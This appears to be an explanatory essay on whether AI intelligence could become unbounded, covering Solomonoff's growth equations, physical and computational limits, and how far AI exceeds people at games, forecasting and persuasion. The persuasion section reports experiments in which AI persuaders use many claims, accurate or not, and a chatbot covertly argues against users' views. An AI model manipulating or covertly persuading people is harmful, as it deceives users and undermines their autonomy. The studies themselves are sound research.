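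OpenAI has suggested another number. On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how smart superintelligence may become relative to people. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), the company thinks perplexity, used alongside other evaluations, is the most promising basis for thresholds, and describes it as its closest approximation of a model's IQ. Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text, and lower is better. If the model gives the word that actually comes next a probability of 1/8 each time, its perplexity is 8, as if it were choosing at random from eight equally likely words.

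Perplexity is precise, easy to compute, and hard to fake on text the model has not seen. It also allows a rough comparison with people. Legg and Hutter reported in 2007 that humans could predict English at about 1 bit per character, against 1.5 bits for the best compression programs of the time. Language models have since gone below 1 bit on similar text, years before anyone could plausibly call them superintelligent, so predicting text better than people do can't be what "smarter than people" means. Perplexity also has a floor, because writers make choices that nobody could foresee. A model near that floor can barely improve its perplexity, but the value of what it can do with its predictions might still be rising quickly.

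## What "infinite intelligence" could mean

A measure of AI can reach infinity while the system it describes keeps making mistakes, as the time horizon does for a model that fails two long tasks in five. Most talk of infinite intelligence is about the systems themselves, though, and it often runs together four claims:

- Intelligence has no upper limit. However intelligent a system is, a more intelligent one is possible.
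- Machines can become far more intelligent than people.
- Their intelligence will reach infinity at some finite date.
- A superintelligence would know everything and be able to do anything.

Even if intelligence has no upper limit, it doesn't follow that AI will become infinitely intelligent or able to do everything. Counting has no upper limit either, since there is no largest whole number, but nobody will ever reach infinity. The record is one million, which an American, Jeremy Harper, reached in 2007 after 89 days of counting aloud. Counting higher also doesn't give a person unrelated abilities, such as speaking French. Intelligence might be similar. If each step above the human level took 100 times the resources of the one before, AI could stall two steps above us, even though higher levels were possible in principle.

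Machines could far surpass people even if intelligence has a limit. Neil Lawrence, a machine learning researcher, compares this to toolmaking in *machine learning futures 6* (2016). Engineers long ago began to make tools that could make other tools, and this feedback led to lathes and milling machines that are more precise than any human, but not infinitely precise. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about a supernova, which is not infinitely hot but is still far too hot for an ordinary flame-retardant suit to protect anyone.

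Even perfect reasoning would not amount to knowing everything. A perfect poker player can't see the other players' cards and still loses some hands.

### Solomonoff's growing community of scientists

The idea that AI could reach infinity at a finite date goes back to Ray Solomonoff, an American mathematician who attended the 1956 Dartmouth meeting where AI research got its name. Genewein and colleagues credit him with the first discussion of hyperbolic growth in AI self-improvement. In hyperbolic growth, the growth rate rises with size, so the formula reaches infinity at a finite date.

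Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, did not model the intelligence of any machine. The quantity that grows in his equations is the size of the computer science community, including machines that can do a human scientist's work:

dc/dt = R·x

d(ln x)/dt = A·c

- c is the size of the community. It starts at 1, the size of the human community alone.
- x is the computing power that a dollar buys, also starting at 1.
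- R is the yearly spending on artificial scientists. R = 1 would buy the equivalent of the whole human community in one year at the starting price.
- A is about 0.17, which makes x double every four years if c stays at 1. Solomonoff took this to be the normal pace of progress.

Cheaper computing adds scientists to the community, and the additional scientists make computing cheaper still. To combine the equations, note that dc/dt is proportional to x, so it grows at the same relative rate, A·c. Its increase per year is therefore A·c·dc/dt, which is also the yearly increase of A·c²/2. So dc/dt equals A·c²/2 plus a constant, and the starting values give

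dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R.

The infinity comes from the c², as a simpler equation shows. Suppose a quantity I starts at 1 and grows according to dI/dt = 0.1·I², where t is time in years. The solution is I = 1/(1 − 0.1t). For comparison, dI/dt = 0.1·I gives ordinary exponential growth. The last column of the table adds a resource limit, using dI/dt = 0.1·I²·(1 − I/1,000).

| Year | Exponential | Hyperbolic | Hyperbolic with a limit |
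| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 9 | 2.5 | 10 | 9.8 |
| 9.9 | 2.7 | 100 | 70 |
| 10 | 2.7 | infinite | 180 |
| 10.1 | 2.7 | −100 | 980 |
| 11 | 3.0 | −10 | 1,000 |

The hyperbolic curve takes 9 years to go from 1 to 10, then 0.9 years to reach 100, 0.09 years to reach 1,000, and so on. Infinitely many of these steps fit into 10 years because 9 + 0.9 + 0.09 + … = 10. On the exponential curve, every tenfold increase takes 23 years, so infinitely many of them would take infinite time.

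After year 10 the hyperbolic formula gives negative numbers, which make no sense for a quantity like the size of a community. The model therefore can't apply beyond the point where it reaches infinity, and it must go wrong somewhere before then. Solomonoff similarly noted in 1985 that infinities in science usually indicate that the equations break down as one approaches them. He thought the critical assumption was that computing would keep getting exponentially cheaper.

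Solomonoff guessed that hardware as powerful as a human brain cost ten million dollars in 1985, and that by about 2025 ten thousand such machines would cost 100 million dollars. Spending ten million dollars a year from then on would make R = 0.1, and c would become infinite after about 11 years. With ten times the spending it would take 4.6 years, and with a tenth, 21.5 years. But he added that "infinity is a bit high" and predicted only that the community would grow by a factor of at least 100 in the 11 years.

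In Solomonoff's equations, c reaches 100 about six weeks before the infinity. By then, a dollar must buy nearly 9,000 times as much computing as at the start. At the old pace of one doubling every four years, 11 years would bring only about a sevenfold improvement. So the finite forecast also depends on the assumption he singled out as critical.

### Why growth would slow down before the infinity

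The right-hand column of the table shows the effect of a limit. For nine years it makes almost no difference. At the end of that time the two hyperbolic curves stand at 10 and 9.8, so someone measuring progress could hardly tell whether a limit existed. The limited curve then flattens and settles at 1,000 within a few months of the date when the unlimited one becomes infinite.

According to *Superintelligence 6*, a summary for readers of Bostrom's 2014 book, Bostrom models the rate at which a system's intelligence grows as "optimization power", the effort that goes into improving it, divided by "recalcitrance", the difficulty of making it smarter. If the effort is proportional to the system's intelligence and the difficulty stays constant, growth is exponential. Growth can be hyperbolic if, for example, the difficulty also falls in proportion as intelligence rises. Growth slows if the difficulty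 eventually rises faster than the effort. Bostrom's formula allows all three outcomes, so it doesn't imply that intelligence becomes infinite.

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord describes another obstacle, which applies even if intelligence has no limit. Solomonoff's equations treat improvement as continuous, but an AI system has to design, train or build its successor before the successor can contribute. Ord calls the time for one round of this the generation time. If it can't fall below some minimum, only finitely many rounds fit into any finite period. Each round adds a finite amount, so the total stays finite, however fast the amounts grow. Reaching infinity in a finite time would require the generation time to shrink towards zero quickly enough for infinitely many rounds to fit.

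Ord illustrates this with a simplified version of Solomonoff's model, in which computing speed doubles in two years, then in one year, then in six months, and becomes infinite after four years. On that schedule, the twentieth doubling takes about two minutes and the thirtieth about an eighth of a second. Within each of those intervals, the artificial researchers would have to design, manufacture and install a new generation of chips.

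Suppose instead that no doubling can take less than a month. The first five still take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and each later one takes a month. After four years, computing is 64 times faster instead of infinitely faster. A year later it is about 260,000 times faster.

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Some improvements are quick, such as rewriting the software around a model, but better pretraining takes months, and a successor to today's most advanced chipmaking process could take decades. He thinks progress could plausibly speed up at first as AI takes over the research, then continue at a fast but steady exponential rate, and finally level off.

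Faster and faster growth is therefore not evidence that a measure will become infinite. Ord gives the example of a measure that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third. If the pattern continued, the measure would rise about 310-fold in a year, and it would still be finite on every later date.

Ord doesn't know whether anyone who uses models that contain an infinity expects the real quantity to become infinite. Ray Kurzweil, the futurist most closely associated with the idea of a technological singularity, thought infinite growth implausible. Ord reports that Kurzweil found it hard to explain how one could get "infinite knowledge, or infinite information processing, from a finite world".

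### When the infinity comes from the scale

A measure of intelligence can become infinite without anything extraordinary happening. Suppose I in the simple equation is the number of tasks a system completes per mistake. Then 1/I is the number of mistakes per task, which falls in a straight line from 1 at the start to 0.1 at year 9, 0.01 at year 9.9 and zero at year 10. I is then infinite, but only because the system has stopped making mistakes on tasks of that kind, and it could still be unable to do anything else.

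Marcus Hutter, who invented AIXI, does the same with chess in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012). Chess has a perfect strategy because it has finitely many positions. If a perfect player scores 1 and the best program at time t scores t, the best score rises steadily to 1. On the scale 1/(1 − score), the same progress reaches infinite intelligence at time 1. Hutter finds the original scale more plausible, because it rates a program that scores 0.001 more than another as only slightly better.

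Ord points out that the logarithm of a quantity that grows without bound also grows without bound, so switching from ordinary to logarithmic scores doesn't change the date of a predicted infinity. A bounded measure such as the Legg–Hutter score rules out infinite scores, but an unbounded one such as Hibbard's hierarchy does not. Someone who predicts infinite intelligence therefore has to name the measure and explain why a bounded one would leave something out.

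Hutter suggests that in a society of agents that are all close to the maximum, a tiny lead might decide who survives or gains power, much as a split second can decide a race. Small differences in a bounded score could then have very large consequences.

### What physics limits

Genewein and colleagues list limits that would apply to any superintelligence, several of which come from physics. The table compares physical limits for a machine at room temperature with a human brain, which weighs about 1.5 kilograms and uses about 20 watts. The machine has the same size, weight and power as the brain. The figures for the brain's processing and memory are upper estimates based on Bostrom's 1998 paper.

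| Limit | What it restricts | Brain-sized machine, at most | Human brain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Speed of light | how fast signals travel | 300,000 km per second | about 0.1 km per second |
| Landauer's principle | how many bits a given amount of energy can erase | 7 × 10²¹ bits per second | 10¹⁷ bits per second |
| Bremermann's limit | how fast a given mass can compute | 2 × 10⁵⁰ bits per second | 10¹⁷ bits per second |
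| Bekenstein bound | how much information fits into a given space with a given energy | 3 × 10⁴² bits | 4 × 10¹⁷ bits |

If current physics is right, these limits rule out infinite speed and infinite memory in any finite machine, but they are far above what the brain achieves. The smallest gap is for energy, where the physical limit is about 70,000 times the brain's estimated rate. Even that limit is not firm, because a computer that erases fewer bits can, in principle, do the same work with less energy. *There is plenty of time at the bottom* (Sandberg, 2018) concludes that today's computers are also far from the physical limits on processing speed.

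The speed of light matters most for very large machines. A signal needs at least 0.04 seconds to cross a distance equal to the Earth's diameter, which would feel like about 12 hours to a mind that thinks a million times faster than a person. A planet-sized superintelligence could therefore think fast in each place but not act as one fast mind, and might work more like an organisation whose offices write letters to one another. Sandberg's study of very large computing systems also discusses the problems of removing heat, supporting the structure against gravity, and noise in communication.

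The speed of light also limits long-term growth. Bostrom pointed out in 1998 that the volume a civilisation can reach by spreading through space grows at most with the cube of time. If it could use everything it reached, its resources would grow eightfold between year 1,000 and year 2,000. Computing power that doubled every year would grow by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ in the same period. Exponential growth must therefore end eventually, but the argument doesn't show that it will end soon.

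A machine can play a game at a superhuman level even where physics may rule out perfect play. The mathematician Claude Shannon estimated that there are about 10¹²⁰ possible chess games. A computer as heavy as the Earth, running at Bremermann's limit since the Big Bang, would have processed fewer than 10⁹³ bits, so it could not have listed every game. A perfect player could examine positions instead, of which there are far fewer, and Hutter thinks the universe might contain enough matter for that. He doubts that it contains enough for perfect play at Go, which has about 10¹⁷⁰ positions. Yet in 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world, using ordinary data-centre hardware.

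### Experiments, missing information and building things

Some limits would remain even with unlimited computing power. For example, experiments on organisms, economies and the weather often have to run in real time. The journalist Kevin Kelly calls ignoring this limit "thinkism". In his *WIRED* essay *The AI Cargo Cult* (2017), he writes that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider.

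That is too strong, because people sometimes find new results in old data, but some questions clearly need new experiments. A superintelligence could still choose its experiments better and run more of them at once. If a crop trial takes three months, a breeder needs five years to run 20 trials one after another, but only three months if they know in advance which 20 to run and have enough fields. Going any faster would require a faster-growing crop or a good enough simulation.

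Every measurement also has finite precision. If the errors in a weather forecast double every two days, measuring today's weather a thousand times more precisely extends the useful forecast by only about 20 days. A system therefore couldn't reliably forecast the weather on a particular afternoon next year, but it could still know the climate well enough to design a good roof.

Solomonoff also noted that announcing a prediction about people can change what they do. If an authority announces that a road will be jammed, drivers may avoid it and make the prediction false. In such cases there may be no correct public prediction, however intelligent the forecaster is. In others, several predictions would each come true if announced, so somebody has to choose among them.

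Physics also limits what a superintelligence could build. Some arrangements of matter are logically possible but can't exist in a finite space with a finite amount of energy. Making the rest takes time, energy and materials, so a superintelligence that had worked out how to build a better chip factory would still have to wait for it to be built.

### Hard problems and unsolvable ones

Computational complexity concerns how the work needed to solve a problem grows with its size. For example, every known method guaranteed to find the shortest tour through a list of cities takes exponentially growing time in the worst case. If each additional city doubles the work, a computer a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more cities. Whether a fundamentally faster method exists depends on the P versus NP question, which is still open.

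If there is no such method, no superintelligence can solve every large case exactly. But it might solve nearly all the cases anyone cares about, or come within a fraction of a percent of the best answer. Real cases are often much easier than the worst ones, which is why a team in 2006 could find a tour through 85,900 points on a chip and prove that no shorter one exists.

Some supposed limits in this area are also only conjectures. AI has refuted the assumptions about 3SUM and shortest paths. Genewein and colleagues mention that it has also produced candidate refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that, in the worst case, the time needed to solve a standard type of logic puzzle grows exponentially with the puzzle's size. Refuting the hypothesis would make some hard problems easier to solve but would not settle whether P equals NP.

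Undecidable problems are different, because mathematicians have proved that no method solves them. The best known is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop or run for ever. Suppose someone had a checker that always answered correctly. They could then write a program that runs the checker on its own code, then runs for ever if the answer is "stops" and stops if the answer is "runs for ever". The checker would be wrong about this program, so no perfect checker can exist.

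The proof shows that no single checker can determine, for every program, whether it stops. It doesn't rule out an answer for any particular program, and many programs obviously stop. Gödel's incompleteness theorem is similar. Any consistent list of axioms that a computer could write out, and that is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, leaves some statements that can't be proved or disproved from those axioms. Mathematicians still proved Fermat's last theorem after more than 350 years. Both results also apply to human mathematicians, so neither gives people an advantage over machines.

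Genewein and colleagues warn that it is hard to work out from the limits on their list whether a concrete feat is possible, such as "curing" ageing, simulating a full human brain, or restoring the climate and biodiversity to their pre-industrial state. Naked mole-rats, for example, hardly become more likely to die as they get older, so the laws of physics don't require mammals to age as people do. But whether anyone could give people the same trait, and how many years of trials it would take, depends on details of biology that nobody knows yet.

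### Kelly's charge

Kelly thinks the fear of a takeover by superhuman AI rests on five assumptions, one of which is that intelligence "can be expanded without limit". He sees no evidence for this, and argues that temperature, space, time and speed are all finite, so reason presumably is too. The analogy is weak, since nobody knows whether space is finite. But his conclusion is probably right for any machine of finite size, at least about how much information it can hold and how fast it can compute.

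But the best-known writers on superintelligence didn't make the assumption. Good predicted in 1965 that an intelligence explosion would leave human intelligence "far behind", which doesn't require intelligence to grow without limit. Suppose the first ultraintelligent machine scores 10 on a scale where people score 1, its successor scores 20, and every later gain is half the previous one. The scores are then 10, 20, 25, 27.5 and so on, which leaves people far behind even though no machine ever scores above 30.

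In the 1998 paper where he defines superintelligence, Bostrom uses the Bekenstein bound and the speed of light to argue that exponential growth in computing can't continue indefinitely. He expected Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power, to become unreliable long before computing reached those limits. Yudkowsky wrote in 2016, a year before Kelly's essay, that superintelligences are "still bounded" and presumably neither infinitely smart nor all-knowing. The three writers do assume that the limit is well above human intelligence.

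Kelly also asks what evidence there is that people are not already at or near the maximum. This is a better objection, and Hutter took it seriously five years earlier. He couldn't rule out that people are already nearly optimal at achieving their goals, because behaviour that looks irrational often makes sense once one knows the goal. But he doubted it, and saw no good argument that humans should be near the top of the scale.

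The physical limits support Hutter's doubt, at least for speed and memory. In *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that physics allows minds that think tens of thousands of times faster than people, never sleep and can copy themselves. That holds even if they think no better than we do. Physics gives much less guidance on the quality of thinking. Stronger evidence comes from fields such as chess, where machines have already passed the best people, so humans were not at the maximum. This doesn't show how much room is left in fields like diplomacy, where nobody has a comparable way to measure skill.

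Kelly also wrote in 2017 that there was "zero evidence" of AI improving exponentially. That was reasonable then, but the time horizons METR measures have since doubled repeatedly.

A version of Kelly's charge applies to some writing on the subject. Ord observes that discussions of an intelligence explosion sometimes tacitly assume that it would stop only at the limits of intelligence itself, and then treat the resulting system as omniscient or perfectly rational. He lists several reasons it might stop sooner. The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows, and the best possible neural network may use its computing power much less well than some other design. The training data may also lack information that people rarely write down, so a system could be extraordinary at mathematics but mediocre at a skill that people learn mostly by watching and practising.

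## How far human performance can be exceeded, task by task

How far a machine can outperform people at a task depends on how close people already are to the best possible performance. In draughts they came very close. Marion Tinsley lost only seven games in 45 years of competition, two of them to the program Chinook. Chinook's programmers later proved that the game ends in a draw if both sides play optimally (Ismail, 2022, *Political economy of superhuman AI*). A perfect machine would probably have drawn nearly all its games against Tinsley.

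Multiplying long numbers also has a finite ceiling, an instant and exact answer. People are far below it, but a pocket calculator almost reaches it. People tend to fall far short of the ceiling when a task takes more calculation, memory or attention than they have. They come close when the task is simple, or when luck determines most of the part of the result that skill doesn't.

A small difference in score can also matter a lot. A typist who gets 99% of words right makes three mistakes on a 300-word page, while one who gets 99.99% right makes one mistake in about 33 pages. The scores differ by less than one point, but only the second typist can do without a proofreader.

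### Chess and Go

The strongest chess engines are about 800 Elo points ahead of the best human, who could expect roughly one draw in 50 games against them. Their distance from perfect play is harder to estimate. Kenneth Regan, an American computer scientist, measured how much players of different ratings lose through their mistakes and extrapolated to a player who makes none. This put perfect play at a rating of around 3,600, which the top engines have since reached on their own rating lists. The engines may be nearly perfect, but more likely the extrapolation was too low or the two rating scales don't match.

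Draws also compress the top of the Elo scale. The best engines draw almost every game from the normal starting position, so organisers of computer championships make them start from openings that favour one side. An engine that drew 98% of its games against a perfect player and lost the rest would have an expected score of 0.49, which corresponds to a gap of only 7 Elo points.

Results can hide a lot of remaining difficulty, though. Computers have worked out perfect play for every chess position with seven or fewer pieces. In one of these positions, the stronger side can force checkmate, but it takes 549 moves that no unaided person could find.

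Go leaves more room to exceed human performance. White normally receives a half-point as part of the compensation for moving second, which rules out most draws, so small differences in skill still produce wins. In 2017 DeepMind rated AlphaGo Zero at 5,185, against 3,739 for the version that had beaten Lee Sedol a year earlier, and the newer program won all 100 games between them. The version that beat Lee was therefore already superhuman but far below the highest level possible.

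Go players can also express a lead in handicap stones, which the weaker player puts on the board before the game starts. Professionals used to guess that they would need three or four against a perfect opponent. In 2018 Ke Jie, one of the best players in the world, took two stones against Tencent's program FineArt and lost. If the old guess was right, FineArt had already closed a good part of the gap between top professionals and perfect play. But the people who made that guess had never seen anyone play as well as FineArt.

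### When success depends on what others do

In chess, a better move is better against any opponent, but in many tasks the performance ceiling depends on the opponent as well as the game. In rock-paper-scissors, nobody can do better than break even, on average, against a player who chooses at random, but a machine could win more rounds than it loses against someone who never plays the same sign twice in a row.

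Ismail takes up a harder case, the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing to stop or continue. In a ten-round version, whoever stops in round k gets k + 1 dollars and the other player gets k − 1. If nobody stops, the player who moved last gets 10 dollars and the other gets 12. The player in round 10 therefore does better to stop, getting 11 dollars instead of 10. Foreseeing this, the player in round 9 does better to stop first, getting 10 dollars instead of 9. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so if both players follow it, the first player stops in round 1 and gets 2 dollars, and the second gets nothing.

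Real people usually continue, at least for a while. Two players who reach round 8 leave with $9 and $7, so a player with flawless logic does worse than almost anyone. Ismail therefore counts a system as superhuman only if it beats people at some games, never loses to them at any, and never plays in a way that experts would judge below average.

He then proves that no such system can exist if a rational person can read its program but it can't predict the person. The person sees when the system plans to stop and stops one round earlier. But the proof lets only one side see the other's plans. It also counts earning less than one's partner as losing, even though leaving with 7 dollars is better than leaving with 2. A fairer test would have the system and the best human play with the same set of partners and compare their total earnings.

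### Pinball and the weather

In 2023 Jeffrey Heninger of the research group AI Impacts used pinball to explain why some things stay unpredictable for any mind. The ball obeys simple laws, but each bounce off a round bumper magnifies any error in the estimate of its position.

Suppose the ball travels 10 centimetres between bumpers, and its centre is 5 centimetres from the bumper's centre when they touch. If the ball arrives a small distance δ to one side of where we expected it, it meets the curved surface at a slightly different angle. In a nearly head-on hit this turns its path by about 2δ/5. By the next bumper it is off course by

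δ + 10 × 2δ/5 = 5δ.

The error grows fivefold with every bounce. An error of one millimetre becomes 25 millimetres after two bounces, about the width of the ball, and after that we can't say which bumper the ball will hit. An error the size of an atom, a ten-billionth of a metre, grows that large after 12 bounces, which takes a few seconds. Measuring more finely than that would mean keeping track of the jiggling atoms in the bumper.

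This calculation doesn't depend on how clever the forecaster is. Systems that magnify small errors in this way are called chaotic, and the weather is one of them. Weather forecasts become random after about 15 days, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

How much this limits a superintelligence depends on how fast the errors grow compared with how far ahead it needs to predict. The planets' orbits are chaotic too, but their errors take millions of years to grow tenfold, so astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead. Some elections look more like pinball. In 2000, George W. Bush won Florida, and so the presidency, by 537 votes out of nearly six million, and a confusing ballot paper in one county may have decided the result. Nobody could have known the winner a year earlier. Small events are much less likely to change the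 result when one party leads by 20 points.

Proving a theorem or finding a flaw in a program begins from a starting point that is known exactly, unlike predicting the path of a pinball. Engineers also avoid chaos by choosing bridge and aircraft designs that damp small disturbances.

Control is also easier than prediction. A good pinball player traps the ball on a flipper and aims again instead of working out its whole path. A machine that could nudge the ball after every bounce would need to predict only one bounce ahead. Similarly, a doctor who can adjust a dose every day doesn't need to know how the patient will respond over a year.

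### Forecasting world events

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think people are already close to the ceiling in some of the areas that worry writers on AI risk. Their *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, predicts that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. The comparison is with "particularly teams of humans and especially if augmented with simple automated tools". The paper makes the same prediction about "persuading people to act against their own self-interest".

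Their reason is that these tasks have a high "irreducible error", which comes from randomness in the events. They accept that AI has far surpassed people at chess, but attribute this to speed, which they consider irrelevant in most areas.

The Brier score, a common measure of forecasts, makes the idea precise. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. If an event has a true chance p and the forecaster says f, the expected score is

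p(1 − p) + (f − p)².

The first term is the irreducible error. For an event with a 70% chance of happening, it is 0.21 no matter who makes the forecast. A forecast of 60% has an expected score of 0.22, so a perfect forecaster would do only 0.01 better on average.

But the "true chance" depends on what one knows. Suppose everybody gives each of 100 events a 70% chance, and about 70 of them happen. A better analyst might see that 50 of them are really 95% likely and the other 50 only 45% likely. The analyst's expected score is then about 0.15 instead of 0.21, although the events are just as random as before. People are near the limit only if nobody could sort the events any better, and nobody has a way to show that directly.

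Ordinary forecasters can certainly be outperformed. Hindustan Times describes a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues in which "superforecasters", the people with the best records, were as reliable about events 300 days away as regular forecasters were about events 60 days away. Chaos therefore can't have been what limited the regular forecasters.

AI has now reached the superforecasters' level on some tests. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from them on its benchmark. The benchmark mixes questions generated from data series, such as share prices, with questions from prediction markets, where people bet on events. On the market questions, a system from the company Cassi AI became the first AI to rank above the superforecasters'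 median forecast.

This evidence has two weaknesses. First, the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, so the comparison rests on a statistical adjustment. *Not So Fast*, published by Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects that AI is being compared with a fixed record of past human performance. Second, entrants can see the current market price and copy it. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that none of the 527 forecasters ForecastBench had tested by August, including the superforecasters, reliably beat that price.

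Metaculus, a forecasting website, avoids the frozen baseline by having its professional forecasters answer the same questions as the bots each season. The scores are averages of 100 times the natural logarithm of a ratio, the probability that the bots gave to what actually happened divided by the probability that the professionals gave it. Below zero, the professionals are ahead. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives these figures for a team of the ten best bots:

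| Season | Bot team's score per question |
| --- | --- |
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April to June 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

A score of −20 means that the professionals typically gave the actual outcome about 22% more probability than the bots did. By summer 2026 the difference was about 0.3%, far too small to distinguish from chance. Four of the ten professionals still finished ahead of every bot. Adding more bots didn't help, since a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

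In September an AI also won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest open to people and bots, and other AIs came second and fifth. Hindustan Times notes that the human entrants are not necessarily the world's best, and that the cup doesn't test forecasts over several years. People may still be better at conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. Experts quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* thought in November that AI was worse than top superforecasters at these.

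The first prediction has narrowly survived as of December 2026, since AI has caught up with a trained team but has not meaningfully outperformed one. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the two computer scientists, counts both predictions as falsified or about to be, which is premature for this one. But we would also see parity for a while if the bots were about to overtake trained teams. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, from July, treats the question as a test case for other skills. If AI levels off at the standard of the best people, that standard may be special. If it keeps improving, we should expect the same in other skills. The essay predicts that we will have a good idea of the answer within a year and a decisive answer within two.

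A ceiling on accuracy doesn't limit how many questions a system can answer. A forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while one from the company FutureSearch costs a few dollars and takes ten minutes. One bot developer turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. He is one winner among many people who tried, but his profit suggests that market prices contained errors a fast and tireless forecaster could exploit.

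### Persuasion

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran the largest direct test of AI against skilled persuaders. In their main experiments, people in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI or a human who argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The table shows how much each kind of persuader changed opinions compared with that group.

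| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement, points | AI's lead, points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics, were paid to prepare for about eight hours, and earned more if they did well. Hackenburg and colleagues coached them by letting them practise against the AI that had beaten them and showing them what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. No individual human did better than the AI's average.

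The AI moved opinions about 1.5 times as far as the uncoached debaters did, so people were evidently not near the ceiling for persuasion by text. The AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to the debaters' length and pace, its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the restricted one made about 12. Across all the groups, more claims went with more persuasion, and accurate claims worked about as well as inaccurate ones. Speed therefore seems to matter in persuasion by text, contrary to what Narayanan and Kapoor expected. A team of people with a library of prepared paragraphs might close part of the gap, but the experiments didn't test this.

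Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction was about persuading people to act against their own interest, and changing one's opinion about a policy requires no sacrifice. Another experiment came somewhat closer to testing it. After a conversation with an AI or a professional fundraiser, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence over the control group, more than three times the 6.6 pence that the fundraisers added. But Narayanan and Kapoor had already discounted an earlier test in which people gave up a £20 bonus, because people often give to charity voluntarily. Giving up £1 is an even weaker test, and nobody has shown that AI can talk people into something they would regret, such as handing over their savings, more often than a skilled fraudster can.

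Decisions about larger sums may be harder to influence. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) describes an experiment in which people decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to give to charity. Some first discussed it with ChatGPT and others with another person, and neither conversation changed their decisions. But those partners were advising, while the AI in the fundraising experiment was trying to raise as much as possible.

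Effects on opinion also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had become too small to detect.

Outside a study, people may also never have the conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use for eight weeks. For some of them, it covertly argued against their view on an economic policy, but only when they raised the subject. This moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 for a single openly persuasive conversation. The covert chatbot was probably limited more by a lack of opportunities to argue than by a lack of skill.

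In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) looks for signs of superhuman persuasion in real campaigns and finds none. This fits the chatbot experiment. A better persuader has more effect in each conversation, but its total influence also depends on how many people will listen and for how long. Higher intelligence may do little to change either.

### Could a machine explain what people can't?

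All the comparisons so far concern how well people perform. David Deutsch, a physicist at Oxford and a founder of the theory of quantum computing, makes a more general claim about what people can understand. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) he argues roughly as follows:

1. Any general-purpose computer can carry out every computation that any other can, given enough time and memory.
2. A mind is a physical process, and a general-purpose computer can simulate any physical process. So no mind can do anything that lies beyond such a computer.
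3. People create explanations by guessing and then criticising their guesses, and no subject is closed to this method. Whatever can be explained, people can explain.
4. A machine could therefore beat people only in speed and memory, and people can add to both with computers of their own.

Deutsch compares the third step to number systems. Roman numerals need new symbols as numbers grow, but ten digits whose values depend on their position can represent every whole number, so no other system could represent more. On this view, people crossed a similar threshold when they became able to explain things at all, and there is no higher one.

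The first two steps are widely accepted, but they don't establish the third. A person who works through a superintelligent program with pencil and paper may not understand any of its conclusions. The evidence that people can explain everything is that we haven't yet found a subject we can never explain, but a mind with a blind spot might not notice it. Deutsch replies that believing something is real but beyond all explanation is no better than believing in magic. That is a good reason to keep working on hard problems, but it doesn't show that human minds in particular can grasp every explanation that exists.

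Those who think minds can differ in quality point to chimpanzees, which couldn't understand algebra however much time they had. Deutsch can accept this, since he puts chimpanzees below the threshold. The example shows that one such difference exists, but not whether there is another above us.

Even if Deutsch is right, being able to explain something eventually is a weak guarantee. Suppose a discovery requires combining five ideas out of 1,000. There are about 8 trillion combinations. A mind with a good sense of which 50 ideas are worth considering has only about 2 million to try, so at the same pace it would make the discovery about 4 million times sooner. Deutsch could call that a difference in speed, but it is much of what people mean when they call one scientist more brilliant than another. A machine with that advantage would make discoveries that human science might not reach for thousands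 of years.

Genewein and colleagues think AI is unlikely to level off at or near human intelligence. Deutsch's argument rules out less than it seems to, because it allows for nearly all the advantages they list for digital minds, which include faster reading, faster thinking, a larger working memory and exact copying.

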